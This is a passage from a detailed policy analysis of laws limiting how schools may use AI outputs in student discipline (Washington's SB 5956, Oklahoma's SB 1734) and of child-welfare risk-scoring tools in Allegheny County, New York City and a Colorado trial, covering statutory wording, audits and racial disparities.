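A pilot programme may explain why the committee changed the bill. At the January hearing, a senator asked about a pilot that used disciplinary history, among other factors, to identify when to intervene. The technologist Jon Pincus later suggested in a letter to the committee, *SB 5956 (AI student discipline and surveillance in schools) testimony*, that a narrow, time-limited exemption might be appropriate. The committee instead weakened the general ban and added section 7(3), which permits calculating a "level of concern" from non-biometric behaviour data when planning support.

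The term "level of concern" comes from Washington's existing threat assessment law, *RCW 28A.320.123 School-based threat assessment program*. Every district must have a multidisciplinary team that assesses threatening behaviour, and must prohibit suspension or expulsion "based merely on" an assessment or a referral for one. Seattle Public Schools' *School-Based Threat Assessment* extends the limit to emergency removal. Washington therefore already had a rule against using assessments made by people as the sole basis for suspension or expulsion, and the bill would have set a stricter rule for software.

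A level of concern and a risk score may be the same number with a different label. If a system rates a pupil 7 out of 10 and the school offers counselling, section 7(3) protects the analysis. But the bill did not require the school to keep that number out of the pupil's disciplinary file, where an assistant principal might later read it while considering a suspension. The number could then influence the decision without anyone noticing, even though the rule against determinative use would still apply.

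Another problem was that section 7(1) preserved schools' authority to "impose student discipline as authorized under state law", whatever the rest of the chapter provided. Read literally, that would cancel the limits on discipline. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the limits with no effect, but a school's lawyer would have had good reason to argue for it.

### Support, objections and failure

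The Senate passed the bill by 35 votes to 13 on 10 February 2026, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). Supporters argued that schools already discipline minority pupils disproportionately and that biased software could make this worse. The Washington Senate Democrats' *Nobles bill to protect students from harmful uses of AI* (2026) quotes Derick Harris of the Black Education Strategy Roundtable as saying that AI can flag vulnerable pupils "without context". Witnesses also cited false weapon alerts in other states.

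Nobody testified against the bill in either chamber. The Security Industry Association did not oppose it but had reservations about its flat ban on using facial recognition to track pupils or identify them in real time. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026), the association wanted schools to be able to use it to find a missing child or learn that a barred person had entered the site.

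Emergencies raise a more serious objection to the evidential rules. The Washington State Register's *WSR 25-09-037* (2025), which contains rules for the state school for the deaf, allows emergency removal when a pupil's presence poses an "immediate and continuing danger" to others. Suppose software reports that a pupil is about to attack someone, and the principal removes him from class before learning anything else. The principal has broken the bill's rules, because the software's output was the only basis for the removal. Supporters said schools could still respond to real threats, and often the principal could read the underlying message in a minute. But a score calculated from dozens of small signals may have no underlying message to read. The bill could have met this objection by letting a school separate the pupil from others for an hour while someone investigated.

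The House committee backed an amended version, with ten members in favour, six against and two making no recommendation. The amendments defined the investigation, extended the bill to all public schools, required vendors to certify each year that they complied, and commissioned a report on whether human review was adequate. The session ended before the full House considered them.

A new legislature meets in 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce the measure. Lawmakers began filing bills for that session on 7 December, according to The Seattle Focal's *Washington Lawmakers Begin Pre-Filing Bills for 2027 Session* (2026), and no new version of the measure had appeared by then.

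### Oklahoma's two requirements

Oklahoma's Senate approved its school AI bill 42 to 0, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Seifried Advances Bill Setting Guardrails for AI in Schools*. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the governor signed it on 12 May 2026. In the final text, the Oklahoma Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 1734*, the "primary basis" rule also covers retention (making a pupil repeat a year). A second rule requires an educator or authorised employee to review AI outputs before anyone uses them in teaching, feedback, assessment or decision-making.

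A teacher who has an AI tool mark 30 essays, looks through the marks and comments, and changes two of the marks has reviewed the outputs. AI was probably still the primary basis for the other 28 grades if she only checked that the comments sounded sensible, but probably not if she read the essays and formed her own view of each. The review requirement has the same weakness as the European test of human involvement, because a reviewer can satisfy it by studying only the output. The primary-basis rule partly makes up for this.

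A school might argue that the essay is always the basis for the grade and that the software only measures it. If a court accepted this argument, the ban would rarely apply to grading, even though grading is the first decision the legislature listed.

The two requirements also cover different software. The duty to review applies to tools designed for pupils and to "classroom" tools, which support instruction, learning, assessment or "educator workflows". A system that searches pupils' messages for threats does not clearly fit either description. The primary-basis rule covers AI tools in general, so Oklahoma limits how much weight a threat score can be given but may not require anyone to review it first. The review duty seems too strict for tutoring chatbots because, read literally, it requires a teacher to approve every reply before the pupil sees it.

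### "Sole", "primary" and "determinative"

Neither legislature defined its key word, but federal courts have interpreted similar words in other statutes. "Sole" is the simplest, because a reason is not the sole reason for a decision if there was a second genuine one.

"Determinative" resembles the "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would have changed if one factor were removed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a sex discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer cannot avoid liability just by citing another factor that contributed to its decision. The opinion gives the example of a collision that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal. Each failure was a but-for cause. Similarly, a score and an earlier offence could both be determinative if the school would not have suspended the pupil if either had been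 absent.

The meaning of "primary" is less certain. In *Malat v. Riddell* (1966), a tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court read "primarily" as "of first importance" or "principally", and held that a merely substantial purpose was not enough. But in *Board of Governors v. Agnew* (1947), a banking case, it held that a firm could be "primarily engaged" in underwriting even if underwriting made up less than half its business (discussed in *Koehring Co. v. Adams*, E.D. Wis. 1978). Neither ruling binds an Oklahoma court interpreting a state law. The *Agnew* reading would make Oklahoma's ban stricter, because AI would count as a primary basis more often.

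| Word | Test | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | Did the school have any other basis for its decision? | A file containing only the output, or other items that staff plainly ignored |
| Primary | Did the output matter more than the other evidence? | Emails, notes or testimony about what staff relied on most |
| Determinative | Would the school have decided differently without the output? | Milder treatment of similar pupils who had no such output |

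### One suspension under both texts

Suppose monitoring software gives a fourteen-year-old boy a threat score of 82 out of 100. His English teacher has told the assistant principal that he "hasn't seemed right lately" but can't give an example. The only earlier incident on his record is a shove in the lunch line a year ago, for which he served a detention. The assistant principal suspends him for five days.

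In Washington, the suspension might be unlawful even without the bill. Ferndale School District's policy, which cites the state's rules, defines expulsion as a response to a "behavioral violation", and the state defines suspension similarly. A score, a worry and a shove that the school has already punished do not amount to a new violation. But a school can often find a minor rule that a pupil has broken, so suppose it cites one here.

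The assistant principal did not rely solely on the score, because the worry and the shove also influenced her. To check whether the score was determinative, a reviewer could look at similar cases. Suppose that over two years teachers voiced similar worries about eleven pupils with one minor incident each and no high score. The school called nine of the families, arranged counselling for two pupils and suspended nobody. This would be strong evidence that the score was determinative and that the suspension broke the Washington bill's rule.

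Under Oklahoma's law the result is less clear. If the assistant principal gave 45 per cent of the weight to the score, 30 per cent to the teacher's worry and 25 per cent to the shove, the score mattered more than either of the others and was arguably of first importance. But it mattered less than the other two together, so the school could argue that most of the basis was human. Nobody records such percentages, and the assistant principal might sincerely remember the teacher's worry as the main reason. Evidence from the eleven other pupils would help the family but would not settle the matter, because it shows only that the score was determinative.

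Now suppose the assistant principal reads the messages behind the score and finds one in which the boy threatens to bring a knife on Friday, and the boy admits writing it. The suspension would probably be lawful under both texts because it rests on his own words. The score was the reason for the enquiry, not the basis for the suspension, even if nobody would have read the messages without it, as the family might object. If courts ignored that difference, a school under the Washington rule could never discipline a pupil for anything it discovered through an alert.

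The case is weaker if the teacher became worried only after hearing about the score, because her concern would then add little evidence beyond the score. But neither text requires the other evidence to be independent of the score, so the school could still count her concern as a second piece of evidence.

### Finding and challenging a breach

Oklahoma requires districts to tell parents each year which AI tools they use, who supplies them, what data they collect and why. It does not require districts to tell parents when a tool has scored their child, so parents may not know there is a score to challenge. In 2026, Colorado chose to require companies that deploy AI in education and other important areas to tell people when it influences a decision about them, HPPR reported.

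Neither text requires a school to record how much weight it gave an output. The software's logs may record when staff opened the score, and emails may show what they said about it, but a family would have to obtain these records.

Neither text has a penalty, a complaints procedure or an express right to sue. In Oklahoma, the State Board of Education may but need not make rules to implement the law. School boards must adopt policies that comply with it before the 2027–28 school year. A family's most practical option is probably to cite the law in an appeal against the suspension, although the same board that approved the software may hear the appeal. The law also preserves boards' authority over "instructional methods or technology use", which a district could cite in its defence.

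A South Carolina bill, H.5253, would have banned automated high-stakes decisions made without meaningful human oversight and let parents seek damages or a court order, according to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026). West Virginia's H.B. 5205 would have stopped AI from making such decisions independently. That limit is weaker, because a school might meet it by having an employee approve each decision. Neither bill was law by 10 June. By then, FutureEd had counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction in 27 states, 11 of them enacted.

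The New York State Assembly's *A. 11662* (2026), introduced on 31 July and referred to committee, would prevent AI from being the "primary instructor" in a classroom. It would also ban humanoid robots from supervising discipline, but it sets no rule about evidence in disciplinary decisions.

### Washington's facial recognition rule

Washington's *Chapter 43.386 RCW* already prohibits using a facial recognition match as the "sole basis" for probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest or search. That wording is the weakest of the three, but the law has more safeguards than either school text. The reason given for the same limit in a separate Washington House bill was that the technology was less accurate at identifying women, young people and people of colour.

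Agencies must train the people who operate a facial recognition system and keep records that allow an audit. They must test the system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They must also tell defendants before trial if they used it on them, so a defence lawyer can ask a judge to examine whether the police had probable cause. Neither school text gives a suspended pupil a comparable right to learn about a score. In 2020 the House voted to let people sue over breaches of the facial recognition law, but the Association of Washington Cities (2020) opposed this, and the final law doesn't include a right to sue.

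Even with these safeguards, police can satisfy a ban on using a match as sole evidence by adding evidence that came from the match. Facial recognition searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees the matched photograph in a line-up may pick it even when the match is wrong. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and a photo line-up of this kind. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Washington's law has no equivalent rule about line-ups.

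## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Washington's bill and Oklahoma's law both tried to limit how far software could decide what happens to a pupil. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a high enough score from software by contrast leads the county to investigate a family unless a supervisor decides otherwise. The county's child protection agency has used this software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), since August 2016 to score families reported for suspected neglect. The county has also let outside researchers study its records and watch its staff at work, which few agencies do.

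### What the score predicts

The AFST estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes this as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". But removal is only a proxy for harm, so a child whose abuse nobody discovers counts as safe.

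Until November 2018, the tool also had a model that predicted whether someone would report the child again, and workers saw the higher of the two scores. The county dropped this model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse, such as repeated reports from an angry former partner.

The developers started with nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 pieces of information about each, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, a 2024 review by the same department. The information came from the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from different public services. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) lists past reports, child protection cases, court and jail records and birth records among the inputs. These cover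 everyone named in the report, including parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. Some versions have also used public benefits, mental health and addiction service records.

The score runs from 1 to 20. The developers ranked the children in the old data by their predicted chance of removal and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups. A child scores 20 if their predicted chance would have been in the top 5 per cent of that ranking. The score therefore compares the child with other reported children and is not a probability. The tool scores every child in the household but shows staff only the highest score.

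Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, and the score plays no part in those decisions. The score can affect whether the county investigates the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. These made up 85 per cent of the reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, and the county investigated about 44 per cent of them.

### From the telephone call to the decision

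For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues watched staff in the county's intake office handle reports in July 2021. In one report, a friend alleged that a single mother was using drugs and neglecting her four children, aged five to seventeen.

A screening worker writes down the caller's account, searches the county's records for the people named and adds anyone else who lives in the home. In this case the worker found that someone had reported the family a month earlier because one child was missing school. There were also pressing concerns about some of the children's teeth. The worker assesses the children's immediate safety and longer-term risk, then runs the tool. It gave a score of 11, which this worker considered low. The worker recommended an investigation anyway because of the combination of alleged drug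 use, young children, truancy and dental problems, and said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

A supervisor then reads the whole report, including the score, and makes the screening decision. If the report has gaps or a child is under four, the supervisor may first send someone to check on the family. If the supervisor screens the report in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home and speaks to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigator must finish the investigation within 60 days. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

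In the standard procedure that Cheng and colleagues describe, the worker makes a recommendation before running the tool, so the score cannot influence it. In practice, workers do not always seem to follow this order. The worker in this example apparently knew about the score of 11 when making the recommendation, and another predicted a high score from a family's long record before the tool returned a 20.

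The score is not based on what the caller reports. One worker complained that it would be the same even if the caller said that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. But because the call and the score come from different sources, workers can use each to help correct the other. The worker's own reading of the family's history is less independent of the score, because the tool uses the same records.

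### When investigation is the default

The first version of the tool labelled a report "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for risk of removal. A supervisor could still screen the report out after documenting and reviewing the reasons. The county now calls this rule the high-risk protocol and applies it only if at least one child in the household is under 16. Staff see the label but no numerical score.

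In November 2018 the county added a low-risk protocol, which recommends closing the report. At first it covered families who scored below 10 and whose children were all over 11. Since October 2019 it has covered families who score up to 12 and whose children are all at least seven. Supervisors can override both the high-risk and low-risk defaults, but staff need their explicit approval only to screen out a high-risk report.

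Even a top score is not formally the sole basis for an investigation, because the file always contains a caller's allegation and a supervisor always makes the decision. But while staff need a reason to investigate most reports, a top score makes investigation the default, and a supervisor must give a written reason not to investigate. If the supervisor does nothing, the score is enough to trigger an investigation even when the allegation is flimsy.

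Figures in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) allow a rough estimate of how often the score is a determinative basis for an investigation. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71 per cent afterwards. If the reports were similar in both periods, then of every 100 such families, 58 would have faced an investigation anyway, the tool added 13, and staff still screened out 29. The score was therefore determinative in at least 13 of the 71 investigations, or about 18 per cent. A ban on sole reliance would probably allow nearly all of these investigations, whereas a ban on determinative reliance would rule out almost one in five.

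Supervisors do override the mandatory label. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21 per cent of the children who had it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a rate of 34 per cent, counting reports instead of children and using the scores that staff actually saw.

Some overrides are easy to justify. In the case that scored 20, a judge had told the county to look into the family of a boy already in custody, and the worker saw no point in investigating his home. An override is harder to justify in writing when the reason is that a mother sounded truthful on the telephone. According to the county's 2024 review, some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues in interviews that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

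Staff may pay most attention to extreme scores even where no default applies. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones.

An error is harder to discover when the score is too low. Cheng and colleagues watched a worker handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool applied the low-risk protocol, but the worker decided to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. If staff had accepted the default, no investigator would have visited, and the county might never have learned whether the allegation was true.

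### The months of wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. Certain database searches wrongly returned zero, so a parent with two previous child protection cases might have appeared to have none. The fault created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

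Workers did not follow the tool blindly, since they treated reports with the same displayed score differently. Among reports that displayed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, as investigators went on to open a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others.

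Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that displayed the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all reports that displayed it. Below the top scores, workers showed little sign of noticing overestimates. This may be because they risk more blame for overriding a high score than a low one.

The study is good evidence that these workers did not simply follow the tool's scores, but the fault was unusually easy to work around because the correct records were still in the Data Warehouse, and anyone who read them could see what the tool had missed. Workers can't catch errors this way when the records themselves are wrong or out of date. The researchers also judged workers against the tool's corrected score, which is only a prediction.

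The workers in the study had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for concern. It found that less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of colleagues who had done the job without scores.

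### The algorithm alone and the algorithm with workers

About half of the reports to the county involve a Black child, although only 13.5 per cent of its residents are Black. Cheng and colleagues compared what workers actually did between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

In April 2022 the county told the team that some identification numbers in its data were faulty and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

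| Who decides | Data | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Original | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the tool | Original | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Algorithm alone | Corrected | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | Corrected | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | Corrected | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

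In both datasets, the gap was less than half as large when workers decided. The cut-off of 15 produces a larger gap than most others would, but the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off the team tried from 10 to 20. In the corrected data, the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced (last row of the table), so workers did more to keep the algorithm's larger gap out of their decisions than to narrow their own gap by using the tool.

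The correction reversed a different result, on whether the algorithm alone was right more often than workers using it. The algorithm was right more often in the original data, by 51.0 per cent to 46.5, but the workers were right more often in the corrected data, by 50.4 per cent to 48.4. "Right" meant agreeing with a later removal or a new report within two months. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the figures which was more accurate.

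Cheng and colleagues also interviewed nine screening workers and four supervisors. Six workers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. One explained that families with private insurance go to private therapists, whose treatment doesn't appear in the county's records. The workers said they adjusted for this. Black families have more contact with public services on average, so the adjustment would narrow the racial gap even if nobody was thinking about race.

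Staff have to guess when they make these adjustments, because they do not see which facts raised a score. Some screeners in the study by Kawakami and colleagues had run the tool repeatedly with slightly different data to work out how it behaved. The county disputes part of their theory, saying that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families who did not receive them.

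### What changed after 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared real decisions from before and after the county began using the tool. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. The paper discloses all of these ties.

The study covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, this gap fell by 3.3 points, or about 31 per cent. Among reports with the highest scores, it fell by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. The county's 2024 review gives a reduction of 83 per cent for the highest-risk reports, but that figure comes from a 2023 draft of the same study.

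An algorithm with a large racial gap of its own could still narrow the gap in workers' decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the county receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white families, and 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white ones get top scores. Investigating only the top scorers would produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Without the tool, workers investigate 80 per cent of the Black top scorers, 50 per cent of the white ones and 35 per cent of everyone else. They therefore investigate 53 Black families and 38 white ones, a gap of 15 points.

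Now the county makes investigation the default, and workers investigate 90 per cent of top scorers of either race. The number of families investigated rises by four to 57 for Black families and by eight to 46 for white families. The gap shrinks to 11 points, but no Black family is spared an investigation.

Such a change is an improvement only if the extra investigations do some good. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as a missed case if the county screened it out and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of reports about white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of those about Black children. Investigations that did not substantiate any allegation fell by 18 per cent for both groups. Among the highest scorers, however, more investigations ended without a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that those families may have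 received other help, which is possible, but the study did not measure it.

The racial gap in removals also fell, by 1.7 points, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker. All these measures are proxies, so they cannot show directly whether children were safer.

The method assumes that the gap would have followed the same course without the tool. The overall gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then widened again, although the reduction among top scorers lasted. The gap changed much less in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but they studied a shorter period and counted children instead of reports.

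Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk default and warn that a tool without one might have different effects. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool without a default, also found a narrower racial gap, but among low-scoring children. The Allegheny result is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid determinative scores, because the default is the part of the system where the score most influences the decision and also the part with the best evidence of making decisions more equal.

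### The audit and the county's reply

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool that mainly analysed the version in use in 2021. The county had given them its records and the weights that the model attached to each fact. *The Devil is in the Details* argues that choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions.

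One such choice was to give the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. The audit's example is a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. If a caller is worried about the five-year-old, the teenager's score puts the family under the high-risk protocol, even though the five-year-old has one of the lowest possible scores.

When the auditors applied the household rule to the county's old data, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The difference was much smaller when each child kept an individual score. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The household rule helps to explain why the mandatory label was so common. Scores of 18 to 20 covered only 15 per cent of the children in the original ranking, but 26 per cent of the children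 in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data had the label.

The county has a reasonable argument for considering every child in a report. Staff had to do so long before the tool existed, because a home that is dangerous for one child may be dangerous for another. But they could still do so if they saw three scores instead of one. A top score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20.

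The audit also criticised the tool's use of facts that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, even without a conviction. This applied to 65 per cent of Black households in the data and 40 per cent of others. When the auditors retrained the model without such facts, its accuracy hardly fell, with the area under the curve going from 0.739 to 0.737. The racial gap in recommended investigations also narrowed only slightly, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points among reports that named at least five people.

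The auditors also found cases whose data were identical except that the alleged perpetrator in one had used the county's mental health or addiction services. That difference raised the score by up to three points, enough to move a family from 15 to 18 and make investigation the default. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the ACLU began its examination after the US Department of Justice became concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities. The same page lists race among the factors behind the score, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say the model does not use it.

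The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. In its 2024 review, the county defends the tool more generally, arguing that the AFST is reducing racial disparities and that the concerns parents, lawyers and social workers raised in a separate set of discussion groups "did not appear justified". The audit examined who gets high scores, while the county relies on studies of whom workers investigate, so the county's defense does not refute the audit. Black families can be more likely to get a high score even if the racial gap in investigations is smaller than before.

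### Why families cannot easily contest the score

To contest a score, a family would have to know that it exists, know which facts produced it, and find someone with the power to change it. According to the ACLU, many families do not know that the county uses the tool. The investigator has never seen the score, so he or she cannot tell the family what it is. If the case goes to court, the argument will be about what the investigator found in the home, so the family's lawyer may have no reason to ask why the county chose to investigate.

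Suppose a clerk enters another man's jail record under a father's name. The mistake raises the family's score to 18, and an investigator visits, finds nothing wrong and closes the case. Neither the screener nor the investigator has a particular reason to check the entry, and the father never learns about it. The jail record stays in the database, and the next time someone reports the family, the tool can count both that record and the earlier report.

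Hiding the score from investigators is still useful because it keeps what they find in the home independent of the score. But the county could disclose the score to the family, with the main facts behind it, once the investigation was over. The father could then correct the jail record, although a parent whose record was accurate would have no way to remove it.

### New York City's ranking of open investigations

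New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has ranked families by computer since 2018, but it does so after an investigation has begun. Its model predicts which children are most likely to suffer severe harm, and a special unit then reviews how investigators are handling those children's cases.

According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) did not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flagged a case. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the evidence ACS handed over in individual cases suggested that such tools existed. The Markup obtained an internal audit showing that the model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. According to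 the audit, the model's predictions were more likely to be wrong than right because severe harm is so rare, but the model still predicted harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one.

ACS replied that staff, never a machine, decide what to do about a family, and that few cases end in removal. The agency had not studied whether the extra review affected case outcomes, but the review can affect the investigation, because a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview more relatives or consult the agency's lawyers.

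*Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), published in March by the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, is the latest official account. It describes the model as predicting substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The model scores every open investigation on its tenth day, and the unit reviews about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, starting with the highest scores. ACS has retrained the model on cases from 2012 to 2022 and says it uses only the agency's own records. The entry does not state whether neighbourhood and the mother's age are still inputs.

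ACS still does not share the scores with investigators or the staff who carry out the reviews, and the entry mentions no notice to families or their lawyers. Even without seeing the scores, reviewers who know that the unit picks the highest-scoring cases can still tell that every family on the list ranked near the top.

The city now lists six ACS tools. One, introduced in February 2025, scores children about 100 days after their family starts receiving support services, so that senior staff can send specialists to the planning meetings of the families at highest risk. Another helps decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. A high score there may help a family get a voucher, so a family with an undeservedly low score could also have good reason to contest it.

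New York may move closer to Allegheny's approach. Erin Dalton, who ran Allegheny County's human services department and publicly defended its tool, now heads the city's social services, according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing Summarizes the Last 30 Years of City Politics* (2026), a critical account of the ACS models. Her agency is separate from ACS. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to tell people when they use an automated tool on them and let them contest the decision. The New York Civil Liberties Union supported the bill in 2025. Several of the parents and lawyers The Markup interviewed that year were hearing about the ACS model for the first time.

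## What social workers did with and without a score

Allegheny County gave its score to all its screening workers at the same time, so researchers could only compare different years. A county in Colorado instead chose at random which families' scores its workers could see. The February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes what happened to 4,681 children whose families came to the county's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. Their trial is the best evidence so far on what a score adds to professional judgement in child protection.

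### How the trial worked

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers went through the latest reports. One member looked up the family's history while another typed notes. The whole team had to agree on whether to send an investigator, and teams sent one for about 30 per cent of the children.

The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The screen also showed this chance as a percentage (under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20), but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. As in Allegheny, the score summarised the family's history and did not include the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all of this history.

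The first time a family was reported, the software randomly assigned it to an intervention group or a control group. For families in the intervention group, someone on the team, usually the supervisor, could open the score after the team had heard the allegation and before it discussed what to do. For control families, the same screen showed no score. Families were meant to stay in their group if they were reported again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. Investigators could not see it.

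The agency had trained workers not to base decisions on the score alone. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and so gets a low score. A high score does not justify an investigation if the caller describes something that is not legally abuse or neglect.

### Fewer injuries and the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency does not write. They counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including emergencies, injuries and exposure to drugs or alcohol. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem. They averaged the six counts into a harm index, measured in standard deviations (a typical distance from the average).

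| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 |
| Hospital visits for injury, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 | −0.065 to −0.003 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits, per child | 0.543 | −0.069 | −0.140 to +0.002 |
| Children in the worst 1 per cent of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.4 to −0.4 |
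| Children removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| Children investigated after the first report | about 30% | +0.1 points | −3.4 to +3.6 |

The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The paper gives the first two intervals, and the others are calculated from its standard errors.

Injury visits fell by 21 per cent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. The true reduction could be from 2 to 39 per cent, and a stricter 95 per cent interval would include no reduction. The evidence for a fall in the harm index is slightly stronger (p = 0.046). Children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, and the fall in the index was about a ninth of that difference.

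Much of the improvement probably came from a few children. The control group had roughly 31 children in the worst 1 per cent of the index, and the slightly larger intervention group had about 16. Some of these children were more than 20 standard deviations above the average, so a handful of them can noticeably change a group's result.

There are other reasons for caution. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, but a simple count of separate visits fell by 13 per cent with weaker statistical support (p = 0.10). The organisation running the software also made errors in the random assignment. The analysis leaves out 238 children whose original group nobody could recover, and 80 others moved from the control group to the intervention group partway through. If those 80 had suffered no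 harm, the index would have fallen by 0.041, which would no longer be significant at the usual levels.

In 11 per cent of the intervention cases, the team tried to open the score but could not because the system was unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

### The results by race, sex and income

Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children in low-income families had more hospital-recorded harm than other children. Black children did too, but the trial included few of them and the estimated difference was imprecise. The estimates suggest that the score reduced these four gaps by 55 to 82 per cent, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps combined. Grimon and Mills have since traced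 this to an error in how they used their statistical software, so older summaries of the trial may overstate the result.

The results on race and investigations are stronger but rest on only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, according to the main regression (the paper's text gives 60). With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The estimated reduction falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant if the analysis also uses hospital records to identify Black children, or if it follows the version that Grimon and Mills specified before the trial.

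### How a score can help when nobody follows it

At every score, teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they could see the score, so the fall in harm did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring families.

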